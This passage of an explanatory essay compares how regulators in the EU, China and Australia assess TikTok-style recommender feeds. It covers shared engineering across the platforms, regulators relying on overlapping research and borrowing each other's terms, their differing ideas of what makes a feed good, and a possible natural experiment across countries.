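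ByteDance built both TikTok and Douyin, so similar complaints about the two apps may partly reflect shared engineering. The complaints about Meta and Xiaohongshu are more useful here because those companies developed their systems separately.

Regulators also read the same research. Suppose four of them each rely on a study that has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all four rely on a wrong study is less than 1% if the studies are unrelated (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008), but 30% if they all use the same one. The Commission's announcements refer only to extensive scientific research, so we can't tell how much its sources overlap with Australia's.

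Regulators also borrow ideas from each other. Carolina Are of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that the EU's action against TikTok might have a "copycat effect" elsewhere. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired part of the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Even "information cocoon" is an American term, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used in his 2006 book *Infotopia*. Two governments that use the same word for a fault may therefore have taken it from the same source.

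The regulators also differ on what makes a feed good. In China, a feed consisting mostly of official news about one government project would satisfy the requirement to promote mainstream values, even though it is narrow. A varied feed full of unapproved news would break the rules even if the user found every item worthwhile. The Commission's definition is also narrower than a general test of value, because its findings concern health and well-being. It would have no reason to object to a feed that filled up with dull but harmless videos, although that is also drift.

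The official evidence therefore supports the idea that recommenders share a mechanism across countries more strongly than the idea that they promote the same content. In several legal systems, authorities describe recommenders that infer interest from behaviour and supply more of whatever held a person's attention. The authorities don't show that this mechanism leads people in different countries to the same kinds of video.

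Regulation may soon make the systems less alike. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher at Curtin University in Australia, told Stokel-Walker that the American version of TikTok has been close to a separate product since new investors took control in January 2026. He expects different national rules to divide platforms further. Isola is less sure that Europe will get a different product, because American states have also sued TikTok over its design.

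If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos in the EU but kept using it in Britain, researchers would have an unusual chance to estimate what it had been promoting in different countries. They could compare changes in French and Polish feeds with those in British feeds. If diet videos became rarer in France while celebrity gossip became rarer in Poland, the same signal would have been promoting different content in the two countries.
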